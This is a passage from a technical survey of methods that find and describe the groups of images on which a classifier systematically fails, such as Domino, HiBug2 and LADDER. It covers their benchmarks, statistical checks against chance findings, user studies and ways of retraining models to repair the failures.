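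Whether Bias-to-Text outperforms earlier methods depends on the measure. Kim and colleagues compared rankings of all the images and found that their keywords identified blond men and water birds on land far better than Domino or the failure direction did. *GH-ESD* compared precision-at-10 and reported that Bias-to-Text scored 0.64 on blond hair and 0.92 on birds, while Domino scored 0.90 and 1.00.

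Bias-to-Text can find only what appears in the captions. A captioning model may describe a bird and its branch but omit that the picture is slightly overexposed. Reducing captions to keywords also discards how objects relate, so "a person behind a bicycle" and "a bicycle behind a person" may yield the same keywords.

### Proposing attributes before looking for errors

HiBug2 describes all the images before looking for errors. It prompts GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, for attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. Some prompts have GPT describe how pairs of images differ, while others have it identify possible difficulties in the task, such as features that make two similar classes hard to tell apart. GPT then gives every image one value, or tag, for each attribute.

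Tagging images produces the table columns that Slice Finder and SliceLine need and that image collections usually lack. HiBug2 searches combinations of these tags, starting with single tags and adding one at a time. Like SliceLine, it discards many combinations without examining them. If a group has fewer than ten images, HiBug2 drops it and every combination that adds tags to it. For combinations of four attributes, this and other shortcuts made the search about 510 times faster than checking every possibility. HiBug2 also drops a combination if the model does better on it than on one of the simpler groups that contain it, because the extra tag then doesn't help explain the model's errors.

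Chen and colleagues applied this to a classifier of five kinds of bear and found 1,086 combinations of three tags on which accuracy was at least 20 points below average. One combination described white teddy bears holding nothing, which the classifier confused with polar bears. Many of the combinations overlap and some are probably chance findings, so there are fewer than 1,086 distinct failure modes. If a classifier is 78% accurate, its accuracy would be that far below average on about 5% of random groups of ten images.

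HiBug2 can also suggest failures that the validation set does not contain. It replaces a tag in a known error slice with the most similar alternative, or prompts GPT for difficult combinations of tags. On new images that matched these suggestions, the bear classifier's performance was 7.6% lower than usual for the first method and 18.4% lower for the second. For an object detector, the drops were 64.6% and 18.0%.

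Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT sometimes assigns the wrong tag, but argue that a few mistakes barely affect a group's average. This is reasonable when the group is large and the mistakes are random, but less so for a group of ten images, or if GPT mislabels the same dark or blurred images that the classifier gets wrong.

### Hypotheses about parts of an image

An object detector draws a box around each object, and a segmentation model marks its exact pixels. Their errors often depend on how objects relate to one another, and separate tags describe these relations poorly. A reader who sees the tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" cannot tell whether the bicycle or the person is in front. *GH-ESD* therefore tests whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

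The phrases come from two sources. A language model lists reasons why the task might be difficult, using only a description of the task. Separately, a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then answers yes or no to whether each region fits each hypothesis. If its raw scores for the two answers are $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, the match is

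$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

Scores of 2 and 0, for example, give a match of 0.88. *GH-ESD* keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the match gets stronger. It sorts the regions with a match above 0.5, fits a line to the errors within a moving window and requires the steepest slope to exceed 0.2.

This test has two weaknesses. If the detector failed on 80% of matching regions regardless of match strength, there would be no trend to find. Small windows can also produce steep slopes by chance. For example, five regions with matches from 0.90 to 0.94 and errors only in the last two have a slope of 30. But an alternative test based on rank correlation and statistical significance gave almost the same overall result, so the method does not depend on this particular rule.

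The team also built a benchmark of about 12,000 images with 42 kinds of failure defined by experts. On the detection half, *GH-ESD* had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. On segmentation it scored 0.805, but it scored zero on one failure, surfboards lying on land. *GH-ESD*'s 102 hypotheses covered 90% of the known detection failures, and 74% of the hypotheses were relevant. HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations covered 71% of the failures, and 36% of the combinations were relevant. These last figures may favour *GH-ESD*, because the same language model wrote its hypotheses and judged relevance.

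The results also depend heavily on the initial proposals. Precision-at-10 was 0.62 with only the hypotheses from the task description and 0.21 with only those from the images. The method therefore works mainly by checking failures that a language model can propose from the task description alone, and the paper acknowledges that its list may be incomplete. The list might never include a faint texture from one X-ray scanner, for example, and a method that starts with words can't find a group that no proposal describes. Domino or an SVM could still return those X-rays as a group without a name.

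### Whether the description gives the reason

None of these descriptions comes from the classifier itself. *CB-SLICE* argues that explanations from a separate language model are disconnected from how the analysed model makes its decisions, and may add the language model's biases. It instead describes errors using a bottleneck model's own concepts.

*VISLIX* explains an object detector's mistakes through a conversation between two models. One asks up to ten rounds of follow-up questions about the image and the other answers them, after which the questioning model summarises the likely cause. The summary can read like a diagnosis, and its fluency makes it easier to overlook that neither model has access to the detector's internal calculations. Their only information is what the image shows and what the detector got wrong. *VISLIX* sensibly lets experts edit the explanations and test their own.

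The best reply to the objection is that a description can be useful even if it only predicts errors without explaining them. An engineer can use "ants on flowers" to decide which photographs to collect, regardless of whether the classifier responds to petals, bright colours or the small size of the ants. Jain and colleagues' ImageNet phrases also worked for other architectures, which would be unlikely if each phrase described something peculiar to how the first network classifies images. That result therefore supports the phrases as predictions, not as accounts of a mechanism.

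A phrase that predicts errors is enough for deciding where to gather data or when to send a case to a person. Removing a cue from the training images also requires knowing that the classifier responds to that cue, since removing flowers would achieve little if it was responding to colour. The claim that a phrase predicts errors needs an independent check too, because when CLIP both selects the phrase and finds the matching images, those images may share something the phrase does not mention. A person who has not seen the classifier's results should choose the matching images instead.

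## How often the methods recover known failure modes

To measure how many failures a method misses, researchers need classifiers whose failures they already know, because a convincing description of one group doesn't show what else the method missed. They usually create such a classifier by choosing a group that the dataset's annotations identify and altering the training data so that the classifier does badly on it. They then hide the annotations from the slice discovery method and check whether any group it returns matches the chosen one.

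### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests, which they call settings. Each setting has a dataset, a classifier trained on it and labels that mark the error slice.

| Data | Rare slice | Spurious correlation | Wrong labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
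| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

For a rare slice, the team reduced a subcategory to between 1% and 10% of its class. For wrong labels, they gave up to 30% of a subcategory the wrong label. For a spurious correlation, they selected examples so that the label and a second attribute had a correlation $\alpha$ of between 0.2 and 0.8. If a share $\mu_Y$ of $n$ examples has the label and a share $\mu_C$ has the attribute, the number with both must be about

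$$n\mu_Y\mu_C+\alpha n\,s_Y s_C,\qquad s=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)} .$$

Suppose half of 1,000 photographs show neckties and half show glasses. A correlation of 0.8 requires 250 + 200 = 450 photographs with both, 50 with only a necktie, 50 with only glasses and 450 with neither. (The paper's appendix omits the square root. Taken literally, its formula would give a correlation of only 0.2 in this example.)

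A setting counts only if the classifier's accuracy is at least ten percentage points lower inside the slice. This rule probably explains why the benchmark has 462 X-ray settings with simulated classifiers but only 221 with trained ones, because training doesn't always produce the intended failure. A method gets no credit for finding other failures a trained classifier may have.

Each method learns its groups on validation data and applies them to test data. The method's score is the precision-at-10 of the group that best matches the planted slice. This is somewhat generous, because a user would not know which group that was. If a slice made up 10% of the data and a method returned five random groups of ten, the best group's precision would be about 0.22 on average.

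Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of the 1,235 settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some of the other groups it found may have been real failures.

To compare the clustering algorithms alone, Eyuboglu and colleagues gave every method the same embeddings. On rare and mislabelled slices in natural images, Domino's mixture model had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639 (95% confidence interval 0.617 to 0.660), about twice that of the next best method, GEORGE. The comparison also included Spotlight and multiaccuracy, but not the SVM method of Jain and colleagues.

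### Reading the confusion matrix

On spurious-correlation slices in natural images, however, the mixture model did worse than a baseline that uses no embedding. The baseline returns the cells of the confusion matrix, such as all the false positives, as its groups. Spurious correlations account for 57% of the settings.

The reason is clearest in a task with two classes, where the error slice consists of the examples whose label and attribute disagree. If a necktie detector relied entirely on glasses, it would be wrong on exactly those examples, so its false positives and false negatives together would be the slice. A real detector relies on glasses only partly. The next table applies invented error rates to the 1,000 photographs above.

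| Photograph | Number | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necktie and glasses | 450 | 2% | 9 false negatives |
| Necktie only | 50 | 50% | 25 false negatives |
| Glasses only | 50 | 50% | 25 false positives |
| Neither | 450 | 2% | 9 false positives |

Of the 34 false positives, 25 wear glasses. Ten false positives picked at random, without any clustering, would have a precision of 0.74 on average. An engineer who looked through them would also have a good chance of noticing the glasses, which only 10% of the people without neckties wear.

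More generally, if a slice makes up a share $p$ of the data and the error rates are $e_1$ inside it and $e_0$ outside, its share of the errors is

$$\frac{p\,e_1}{p\,e_1+(1-p)\,e_0}.$$

When both attributes are evenly split, a correlation of $\alpha$ gives $p=(1-\alpha)/2$, so the slices in this benchmark would cover between 10% and 40% of the data. A rare slice with $p=0.01$ and the same error rates would supply only 20% of the errors. The mixture model is most useful in such cases, where a method would have to separate the slice's errors from the other 80%.

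An engineer who suspects a spurious correlation should therefore start by comparing the false positives with the true negatives, and the false negatives with the true positives. A high precision-at-10 on a correlation slice is evidence for a clustering method only if it exceeds the slice's share of the errors in the relevant cell. However, the confusion matrix doesn't separate errors of the same type by cause, so if glasses cause some false positives and dark jackets cause others, both end up in the same cell.

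### SpotCheck and PlaneSpot

Nobody can list every failure of a classifier trained on real photographs, so researchers using a benchmark like Domino's cannot tell a false discovery from a real failure that has no label. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem with SpotCheck, which generates simple synthetic images in which the classifier has to detect a square. The images may also contain rectangles, circles or text, and the objects vary in size, colour and texture.

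Each planted failure affects images that share a combination of five to seven features, such as striped orange squares with orange text on a speckled background. The researchers reversed the training labels of every image with that combination. The resulting classifiers were almost always wrong on these images and about 99% accurate on other images, so they had no other large failures.

Suppose a method returns groups $G_1,\dots,G_K$ and the true failures are $F_1,\dots,F_M$. A group belongs to a failure if its precision, $P(G_k,F_m)=|G_k\cap F_m|/|G_k|$, is at least $\lambda_p$. The method has found a failure if the groups that belong to it jointly cover at least a share $\lambda_r$ of its images. Let $U_m$ be the union of those groups. The discovery rate is the share of failures found, and the false discovery rate is the share of groups that belong to no failure:

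$$\text{DR}=\frac1M\sum_{m}\mathbf 1\!\left[\frac{|U_m\cap F_m|}{|F_m|}\ge\lambda_r\right],\qquad \text{FDR}=\frac1K\sum_k\mathbf 1\!\left[\max_m P(G_k,F_m)<\lambda_p\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On SpotCheck, both thresholds were 0.8. Suppose a failure covers 100 images, and a method returns two separate groups of 50 images that each contain 45 from the failure. Both groups have a precision of 0.9 and together they cover 90% of the failure, so the method has found the failure. If the method also ranks a group with a precision of 0.6 ahead of them, the discovery rate is still 1 but the false discovery rate is one third. Precision-at-10 measures neither coverage nor false discoveries.

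Plumb and colleagues also introduced a method, PlaneSpot, which examines one class at a time. It reduces the classifier's activations to two dimensions using scvis, a technique that biologists developed to identify types of cell. It scales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds a third, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight $w$. It then fits an ordinary Gaussian mixture to the three coordinates, choosing the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

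In tuning runs, adding the confidence coordinate at the chosen weight of only 0.025 raised the discovery rate from 0.57 to 0.95. A Gaussian mixture can learn a separate width for each coordinate, which probably explains why a coordinate with such a small range can still separate clusters.

Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot with Spotlight, Domino and Barlow. Barlow, which Singla and colleagues published in 2021, trains a decision tree to predict errors, splitting the data on one feature at a time. The features come from a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input images.

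The table also includes tests on two collections of real photographs, COCO and OpenImages. In the COCO tests, the researchers mislabelled groups of photographs, such as those showing zebras or those showing elephants with people, and trained classifiers to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. In the OpenImages tests, they mislabelled photographs of particular kinds of bird.

| Method | SpotCheck, discovery rate | SpotCheck, false discovery rate | COCO, discovery rate | OpenImages, discovery rate |
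|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Discovery rates were lower on real photographs even though the thresholds were looser. Both thresholds were 0.5 on COCO, and on OpenImages a method needed to cover only 30% of a failure. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on COCO is uncertain, since both rates have a standard error of 0.05. The average false discovery rate leaves out every test in which a method found nothing, which makes Barlow's low rate less impressive.

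### What made discovery harder

All four methods found a smaller share of the failures when a classifier had two or three instead of one. Much of this drop came from merging several failures into one group. In tests where PlaneSpot missed a failure, an average of 57% of the missed images were in such groups. Plumb and colleagues inspected the maps for ten of the worst cases and could see the failures as separate clusters in eight, so the clustering step caused these errors, not the embedding. They warn that Domino's benchmark may overstate how well methods perform because it plants only one failure at a time.

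Narrow failures were also harder to find for every method except Spotlight. Each feature added to a failure's definition roughly halves the number of matching images, so a failure defined by seven features has about a quarter as many examples as one defined by five. On COCO, all four methods were worse at finding failures defined by two objects, such as elephants with people, than failures defined by one. The position-dependent failures mentioned earlier were also difficult for all four.

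The methods' settings had a large effect on how many failures they found. Domino's discovery rate in the tuning runs was 0.48 with $\gamma=5$, 0.72 with $\gamma=10$ and 0.60 with $\gamma=20$. Spotlight found 88% of the failures with a minimum region size of 1% or 2% of the data, but only about half with 0.5% or 4%. The 1% and 2% settings had the same average but differed in how well they found broad and narrow failures, so one setting may not suit every failure in a classifier.

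Plumb and colleagues chose these settings using 20 extra classifiers with known failures. An engineer with a new model usually has no known failures to tune on. The engineer could plant a failure in a copy of the model and tune the method on that, but the best settings for the planted failure may be wrong for the real ones.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Those results date from 2022 and 2023, and later results do not fully match them. Yu and colleagues ran PlaneSpot on 886 publicly available settings from Domino's benchmark, and it came last. Its precision-at-10 was 0.261 on spurious correlations, 0.181 on rare slices and 0.294 on wrong labels. Domino scored higher on all three, and almost three times as high on rare slices.

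The rankings may reverse partly because the benchmarks contain different kinds of failure. SpotCheck's classifiers are wrong on nearly every planted image, so confidence separates the failures cleanly, while a classifier in Domino's benchmark may be only ten percentage points less accurate on the slice. The rankings therefore apply to particular benchmarks. *CB-SLICE* is a newer comparison that includes several clustering methods but not the SVM method.

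Gannamaneni and colleagues tested Domino, which is a mixture model, a linear method based on SVMs, and Spotlight on the network that often failed to recognise people in hats. Nobody had planted this failure. As a reference, they ran SliceLine on CelebA's human annotations, and the five worst groups it found all involved hats. They measured how well each method's top group matched these five using the Jaccard index, the number of images in both groups divided by the number in either. The scores were 0.13 to 0.24 for Domino, 0.31 to 0.32 for Spotlight and 0.11 to 0.16 for the SVM method.

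Gannamaneni and colleagues call this overlap quite low. But the Jaccard index is also low when one group is much larger than the other, even if the larger group contains all of the smaller one. The sizes and error rates they report are enough to estimate what each group contained.

| Images | Share with hats | Share showing women in hats |
|---|---|---|
| Domino's top group | 36% | 14% |
| Spotlight's top group | 81% | 42% |
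| All of the network's errors | 38% | 18% |

By this estimate, Spotlight largely isolated the photographs with hats, while Domino's group did no better than a random sample of errors. The SVM method is harder to assess because its reported figures imply that its group came from only about half of the photographs, and the estimated share with hats is between 39% and 65%.

This test covers one network, one dataset and only the first group from each method, so it cannot rank the methods in general. Neither this test nor the 2023 comparison by Yenamandra and colleagues shows a reliable advantage for mixture models or linear classifiers.

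### Evidence from medical images

Liu and colleagues trained 100 small classifiers for each type of planted failure in chest X-rays. Grouping by images did not isolate the failure caused by wrong labels, but the groups still helped describe it. They looked for words that were more common in the records of misclassified X-rays than in those of correctly classified ones. Within the groups, "portable" stood out. This pointed to the frontal X-rays they had mislabelled, but only for someone who knew that technicians use portable machines for a particular kind of frontal X-ray. When they analysed all the errors together, they found only "normal".

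Failures that nobody planted are closer to what a hospital would face, but researchers cannot calculate a discovery rate for them. They can only test explanations suggested by the groups a method finds. For each condition, Olesen and colleagues clustered patients who had it separately from those who did not. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (1 or 0). To avoid selecting a cluster by chance, they accounted for the uncertainty in each score, which they estimated by resampling the cluster.

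The earlier figures for ECG cables covered only patients without atelectasis. Olesen and colleagues also checked patients with the condition, again using 100 X-rays from each cluster.

| Patients | Cables in the worst cluster | Cables in the best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The reversal between the rows suggests a shortcut rather than poor image quality, for the same reason as with the front-to-back X-rays. However, the researchers who labelled the cables were not radiologists and did not test the effect of removing the cables from the images.

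Bissoto and colleagues first tested a version of Domino on X-rays to which they had added two marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. They treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as a hidden one. Grouping the X-rays by the lines missed a much larger accuracy gap caused by the tag, but Domino's groups revealed it without information about either mark.

The method also found low-accuracy groups in unaltered images. On chest X-rays, it consistently found groups below 60% accuracy, although most groups were close to 90%. Grouping patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex revealed no group that low. On skin lesions, one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions had only 5% accuracy.

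Larger accuracy gaps alone do not show that Domino's groups are more meaningful than groups based on recorded attributes such as age. In the group with 5% accuracy, the classifier got only about 37 of the 738 lesions right, so more than nine tenths of the group must have been benign lesions that it called malignant. As with the worst chest X-ray groups, the clustering could have formed this group mainly from the classifier's predictions, which had an exponent of 50. Groups based on recorded attributes do not have this advantage.

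Sometimes a model is only slightly less accurate on a discovered group than it is overall. For X-rays of healthy patients, Yu and colleagues found that the classifier was 91.0% accurate overall, 88.4% accurate on Domino's group and 64.9% accurate on Spotlight's group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) raises the related concern that groups discovered in medical images may have no clear meaning to a clinician, even when they differ from one another.

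### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

The causes of failure that benchmarks imitate do occur in practice. Eyuboglu and colleagues survey thirteen published failures and attribute seven to spurious correlations, five to rare groups and one to wrong labels. For example, classifiers that predict gender from iris photographs may rely on mascara. But such a survey includes only failures that someone has noticed and described, and benchmark designers can plant only failures that the annotations record, so both leave out failures that are hard to put into words.

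The way researchers plant a failure may also matter. Plumb and colleagues reversed every label in the chosen group because weaker ways of planting a failure often didn't work. When they reversed each label with a probability of 50%, the intended failures appeared in 36 of 50 tests. At 30%, they appeared in only five. Leaving the group out of the training data never worked, probably because a classifier that has seen many squares can recognise one in an unfamiliar combination. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, however, reduced accuracy on dolphins in real photographs by removing most of the dolphin photographs from the training data.

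A classifier trained on reversed labels for a group must learn to recognise that group to get it wrong, so its activations probably separate the group better than those of a classifier that fails on a group because it is rare. SpotCheck may therefore favour methods that use the classifier's own activations, such as PlaneSpot and Spotlight. Domino's discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80 when Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP with those activations, which fits this explanation.

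Benchmarks also tend to keep the stronger failures. In the main COCO experiment, Plumb and colleagues excluded 25 of the 90 classifiers because they had not learned all the intended failures. Classifiers were less likely to learn narrow failures when the researchers tried to plant several, so the remaining tests contained more of the broad failures that are easier to find. Domino's ten-point margin also excludes weak failures. These exclusions probably make the methods look better than they would on a typical model, but the methods also get no credit for finding real but unlabelled failures, which makes them look worse. The 36% recovery rate is therefore not an estimate of the share of failures Domino would find in a new classifier.

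## Confirming a discovered failure and correcting the model

Slice discovery methods choose groups partly based on the classifier's errors, so a description such as "zebras with people" is a hypothesis about where the classifier fails. An engineer has to test it before collecting new photographs or retraining the model.

### The selection trap

In the zebra example from Plumb and colleagues, the classifier is right on 90% of zebras with people, but a group containing only its mistakes on these pictures has an accuracy of 0%. Looking at more pictures from the group would not reveal that it leaves out the correct predictions, because every picture in it does show a zebra with people. If the classifier is also right on 90% of other zebras, the people make no difference to its accuracy.

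To avoid this problem, the engineer writes down what the group's members have in common, collects new pictures that fit this description without looking at the classifier's predictions, and measures the error rate on them. In 100 new pictures of zebras with people, the classifier would make about ten mistakes. Ten mistakes in 100 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 18%, which rules out an error rate near 100%.

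New pictures do not confirm a failure if they are still assigned to the group using the classifier's predictions. Domino's mixture model can use both the label and the prediction to assign a new example to a component. A component of missed zebras would then contain only missed zebras again, and the classifier's accuracy on it would still be 0%.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes SemSlicer, a tool meant to find every example that fits a description. The paper presents slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses and SemSlicer as a way to test them. A complete slice includes the examples the classifier gets right as well as those it gets wrong, so it gives a fair measure of the classifier's accuracy on that kind of example, as long as SemSlicer doesn't tend to leave out the images the classifier gets wrong.

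### Testing many candidates

Testing many groups creates another problem, because some will look bad by chance. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10% on every kind of image, and an engineer examines 25 random groups of 40 images. A group contains four errors on average. The probability that a particular group contains nine or more is

$$P(X\ge 9)=\sum_{m=9}^{40}\binom{40}{m}\,0.1^{m}\,0.9^{40-m}\approx 0.0155 ,$$

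and the probability that at least one of the 25 groups does is

$$1-(1-0.0155)^{25}\approx 0.32 .$$

The engineer therefore has about a one in three chance of finding a group with an error rate of at least 22.5%, more than twice the true rate.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For an overall risk of 5%, the probability for each group has to be below 0.05/25 = 0.002. The table shows that this requires 11 errors.

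| Errors in 40 images | Chance for one group | Chance for at least one of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 1.55% | 32% |
| 10 or more | 0.51% | 12% |
| 11 or more | 0.15% | 4% |

Holm's correction gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. It sorts the probabilities and compares the smallest with 0.05/25, the next with 0.05/24 and so on, until one exceeds its limit.

Either correction makes real failures easier to miss. A group with a true error rate of 20% would have 11 or more errors in 40 images only 16% of the time. With 200 images per group, the Bonferroni limit is 34 errors, and the same group would reach it about 88% of the time.

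Testing fewer hypotheses also helps. If the engineer uses the validation set to choose three descriptions and tests only those on new images, the limit is 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and nine errors in 40 are enough. The new images are essential because correcting for 25 tests does not account for a method's search for errors in the validation set.

Correcting for multiple testing also doesn't fix a test with a poor comparison. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tests suspected shortcuts by editing images, for example by replacing the background, and measuring how much the classifier's score changes. The original test used Holm's correction and compared these changes with the effect of minor pixel edits. It wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. Almost any large edit changes the score of an image on which the classifier is unusually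 confident or unsure. When Alavi used the placebo edits as the comparison instead, the false confirmations disappeared and the real ones remained.

### How often people describe failures correctly

Johnson and colleagues tested whether slice discovery helps people form correct hypotheses. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs, without planting any errors, and chose five classes: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each class they took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of errors as a baseline, for a total of 60 groups.

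The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups of up to 20 images and did not know which method had produced each group. For each group, they described where the model seemed to fail, marked the images that fitted their description and rated how hard the group was to describe. The study produced 180 descriptions, three for each group.

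To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to find similar images and kept up to 40 that matched it. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical images of the class. They found enough matching images to test 136 descriptions.

| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted, out of 20 |
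|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. The two methods' groups were equally coherent by this measure, yet their shares of correct descriptions differed by 24 percentage points. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

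Johnson and colleagues suggest that the selection trap explains this result. Participants also differed in how they interpreted the groups. All three agreed on the description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, such as one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three gave different descriptions.

The check was also imperfect because CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical views, which are easier to recognise. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. The researchers therefore compared each retrieved sample with another retrieved sample. In a small test with five descriptions, ranking the images differently reduced accuracy on the matching ones from 47% to 30%. The study's main findings held under each version of the check, but the size of a measured gap depends on how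 the images are selected. The matching images also came from the test set that the algorithms had searched, so they may have included some of the original errors.

In a later user study by Chen and colleagues, four practitioners compared HiBug2 with its predecessor on a classifier of bear species and chose which method they preferred for coherence, coverage, insight and ease of use. Their preferences do not show whether the descriptions were correct.

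Interactive tools such as *VISLIX* can encourage users to check their hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues recommend that such tools also retrieve counterexamples, because showing users only the images most similar to their hypothesis may reinforce a false belief.

### Giving difficult examples more weight

Once new data confirm a failure, the simplest correction is to give the difficult examples more weight in training. Jain and colleagues tested this on the CelebA age classifier. They applied their SVMs to the training images, doubled the loss on every image the SVMs flagged, and retrained the network. For comparison, they used the true gender labels to double the loss on all images of old women and young men. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

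| Training | Old women | Young men | Old men | Young women | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.2% | 56.8% | 90.4% | 91.5% | 79.5% |
| Double weight, SVM flags | 56.8% | 59.0% | 90.1% | 90.3% | 79.6% |
| Double weight, true labels | 56.9% | 60.0% | 87.2% | 89.6% | 79.7% |

The SVM flags worked almost as well as the true labels and did less harm to old men, but the gap between old men and old women shrank only from 36.2 to 33.3 points. The true labels helped the difficult groups only slightly more, so the weakness is probably in the weighting rather than the SVMs. A network that can memorise its training images soon has little loss left on them, and doubling a loss near zero has little effect.

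### Adding real examples

New examples give a network information it cannot get from the images it has already memorised. Jain and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-100 networks whose training data had few images of one subcategory in each broad category. For each broad category, they added the 100 unused images with the most negative SVM decision values. Overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.0%, compared with 71.2% when they added the same number of random images and 71.6% when they added the images on which the network was least confident.

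Two thirds of the overall gain therefore came from having more data. The SVMs' selections had a clearer advantage on the underrepresented subcategories, where they improved accuracy more than either alternative. This fits the method's purpose, since a small group has little influence on overall accuracy.

The images in the pool need class labels, because each class has its own SVM. A team with unlabelled images could instead use a description to decide which ones to label. The pool must also contain the difficult cases. If a hospital has few X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs, ranking its archive can find only those few.

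### Training on generated images

A diffusion model can generate missing examples from a description. Jain and colleagues used captions for hard images, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass", to generate 100 images for each CIFAR-10 class. They then retrained only the last layer of the weaker classifier. As controls, they generated the same number of images from captions for easy images and from generic captions such as "a photo of a cat".

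The hard images improved accuracy more than the generic images did on the real test images closest to the hard captions. The easy images had no comparable advantage on the test images closest to the easy captions, perhaps because the network already handled those well. But overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8% with the hard images, 78.5% with the easy images and 78.4% with the generic ones. The drop with the generic images, which did not target a failure, was more than half as large as the drop with the hard images.

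Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, applied a similar method to ImageNet. ChatGPT listed unusual backgrounds for each class, and CLIP matched them to half of the classifier's errors. A diffusion model then generated images of objects against the backgrounds that appeared most often among these errors. The researchers trained a new last layer with the loss

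$$L=L_{\text{original}}+\lambda L_{\text{generated}},$$

usually with $\lambda=0.5$, so that the generated images had less influence than the originals. They tested it on the other half of the errors.

After the correction, ResNet-50, a standard network, got 27.2% of these held-out errors right. With images generated from class names alone, it got 10.7% right. Knowing the backgrounds therefore helped considerably, but a sizeable part of the improvement did not depend on them. The correction fixed between 21% and 28% of the errors for the ResNet family and as few as 13% for some other networks.

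A test set that contains only past errors also exaggerates the benefit, because its accuracy starts at zero and cannot fall. ResNet-50 originally misclassified 23.7% of a separate test set. Correcting 27.2% of those errors would have raised accuracy by about 6.4 points if nothing else had changed, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, from 76.3% to 76.7%. If the repair rate was the same on the separate test set, the new layer must also have misclassified about 6% of that set's images that the old layer had classified correctly, measured as a share of the whole set.

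Generated images can also carry the wrong label. *SafeFix* (2025) therefore validates synthetic images before adding them to the training data. Alavi measured how much wrong labels can harm a classifier of land birds and water birds that could rely on two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training on images with random backgrounds gave 93.4% accuracy on the worst group. This fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edited images showed a bird of the other class but kept the original label.

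A small audit cannot easily rule out such mistakes. If a reviewer checks 50 random edits and finds none wrong, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 5.8% ($1-0.05^{1/50}$), which is above the rate that did so much harm in this experiment. Randomising both the background and the watermark made the classifier more robust to mislabelled edits.

### LADDER: one correction for each hypothesis

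*LADDER* combines discovery, testing and correction. It maps the classifier's activations into an image-text space and, for each class, subtracts the average mapped activation for errors from the average for correct predictions. It then retrieves the captions or medical reports closest to this difference. A language model uses these texts to propose attributes that the classifier may rely on, such as a chest drain.

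To test a hypothesis that an attribute affects accuracy, *LADDER* scores how closely each image matches sentences about that attribute and compares accuracy on images with high and low scores. Accuracy on water birds was 97.3% for birds in flight and 68.6% for the rest. For collapsed lungs, accuracy was about 98% with a chest drain and 31% without one.

The 31% figure may reflect a mild form of the selection trap. In the correction experiment, the original classifier was 60.3% accurate on collapsed lungs without drains. Differences in test data or thresholds could explain part of the discrepancy. But *LADDER* computes its attribute scores from the classifier's activations, which also determine the classifier's predictions. The classifier is therefore more likely to miss a collapsed lung when the X-ray has a low drain score, whether or not a drain is visible.

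The correction step uses these scores as substitute labels. For each hypothesis, *LADDER* builds a held-out dataset balanced on the attribute and retrains the classifier's last layer on it. For a new image, *LADDER* uses the layer retrained for the hypothesis with the highest score.

The next table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as collapsed lungs without drains. It compares the results with ordinary training and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on data balanced using group labels supplied by people.

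| Data | Ordinary training | DFR | *LADDER* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 62.2% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 60.3% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Mammograms (RSNA) | 69.8% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| Mammograms (VinDr) | 45.6% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

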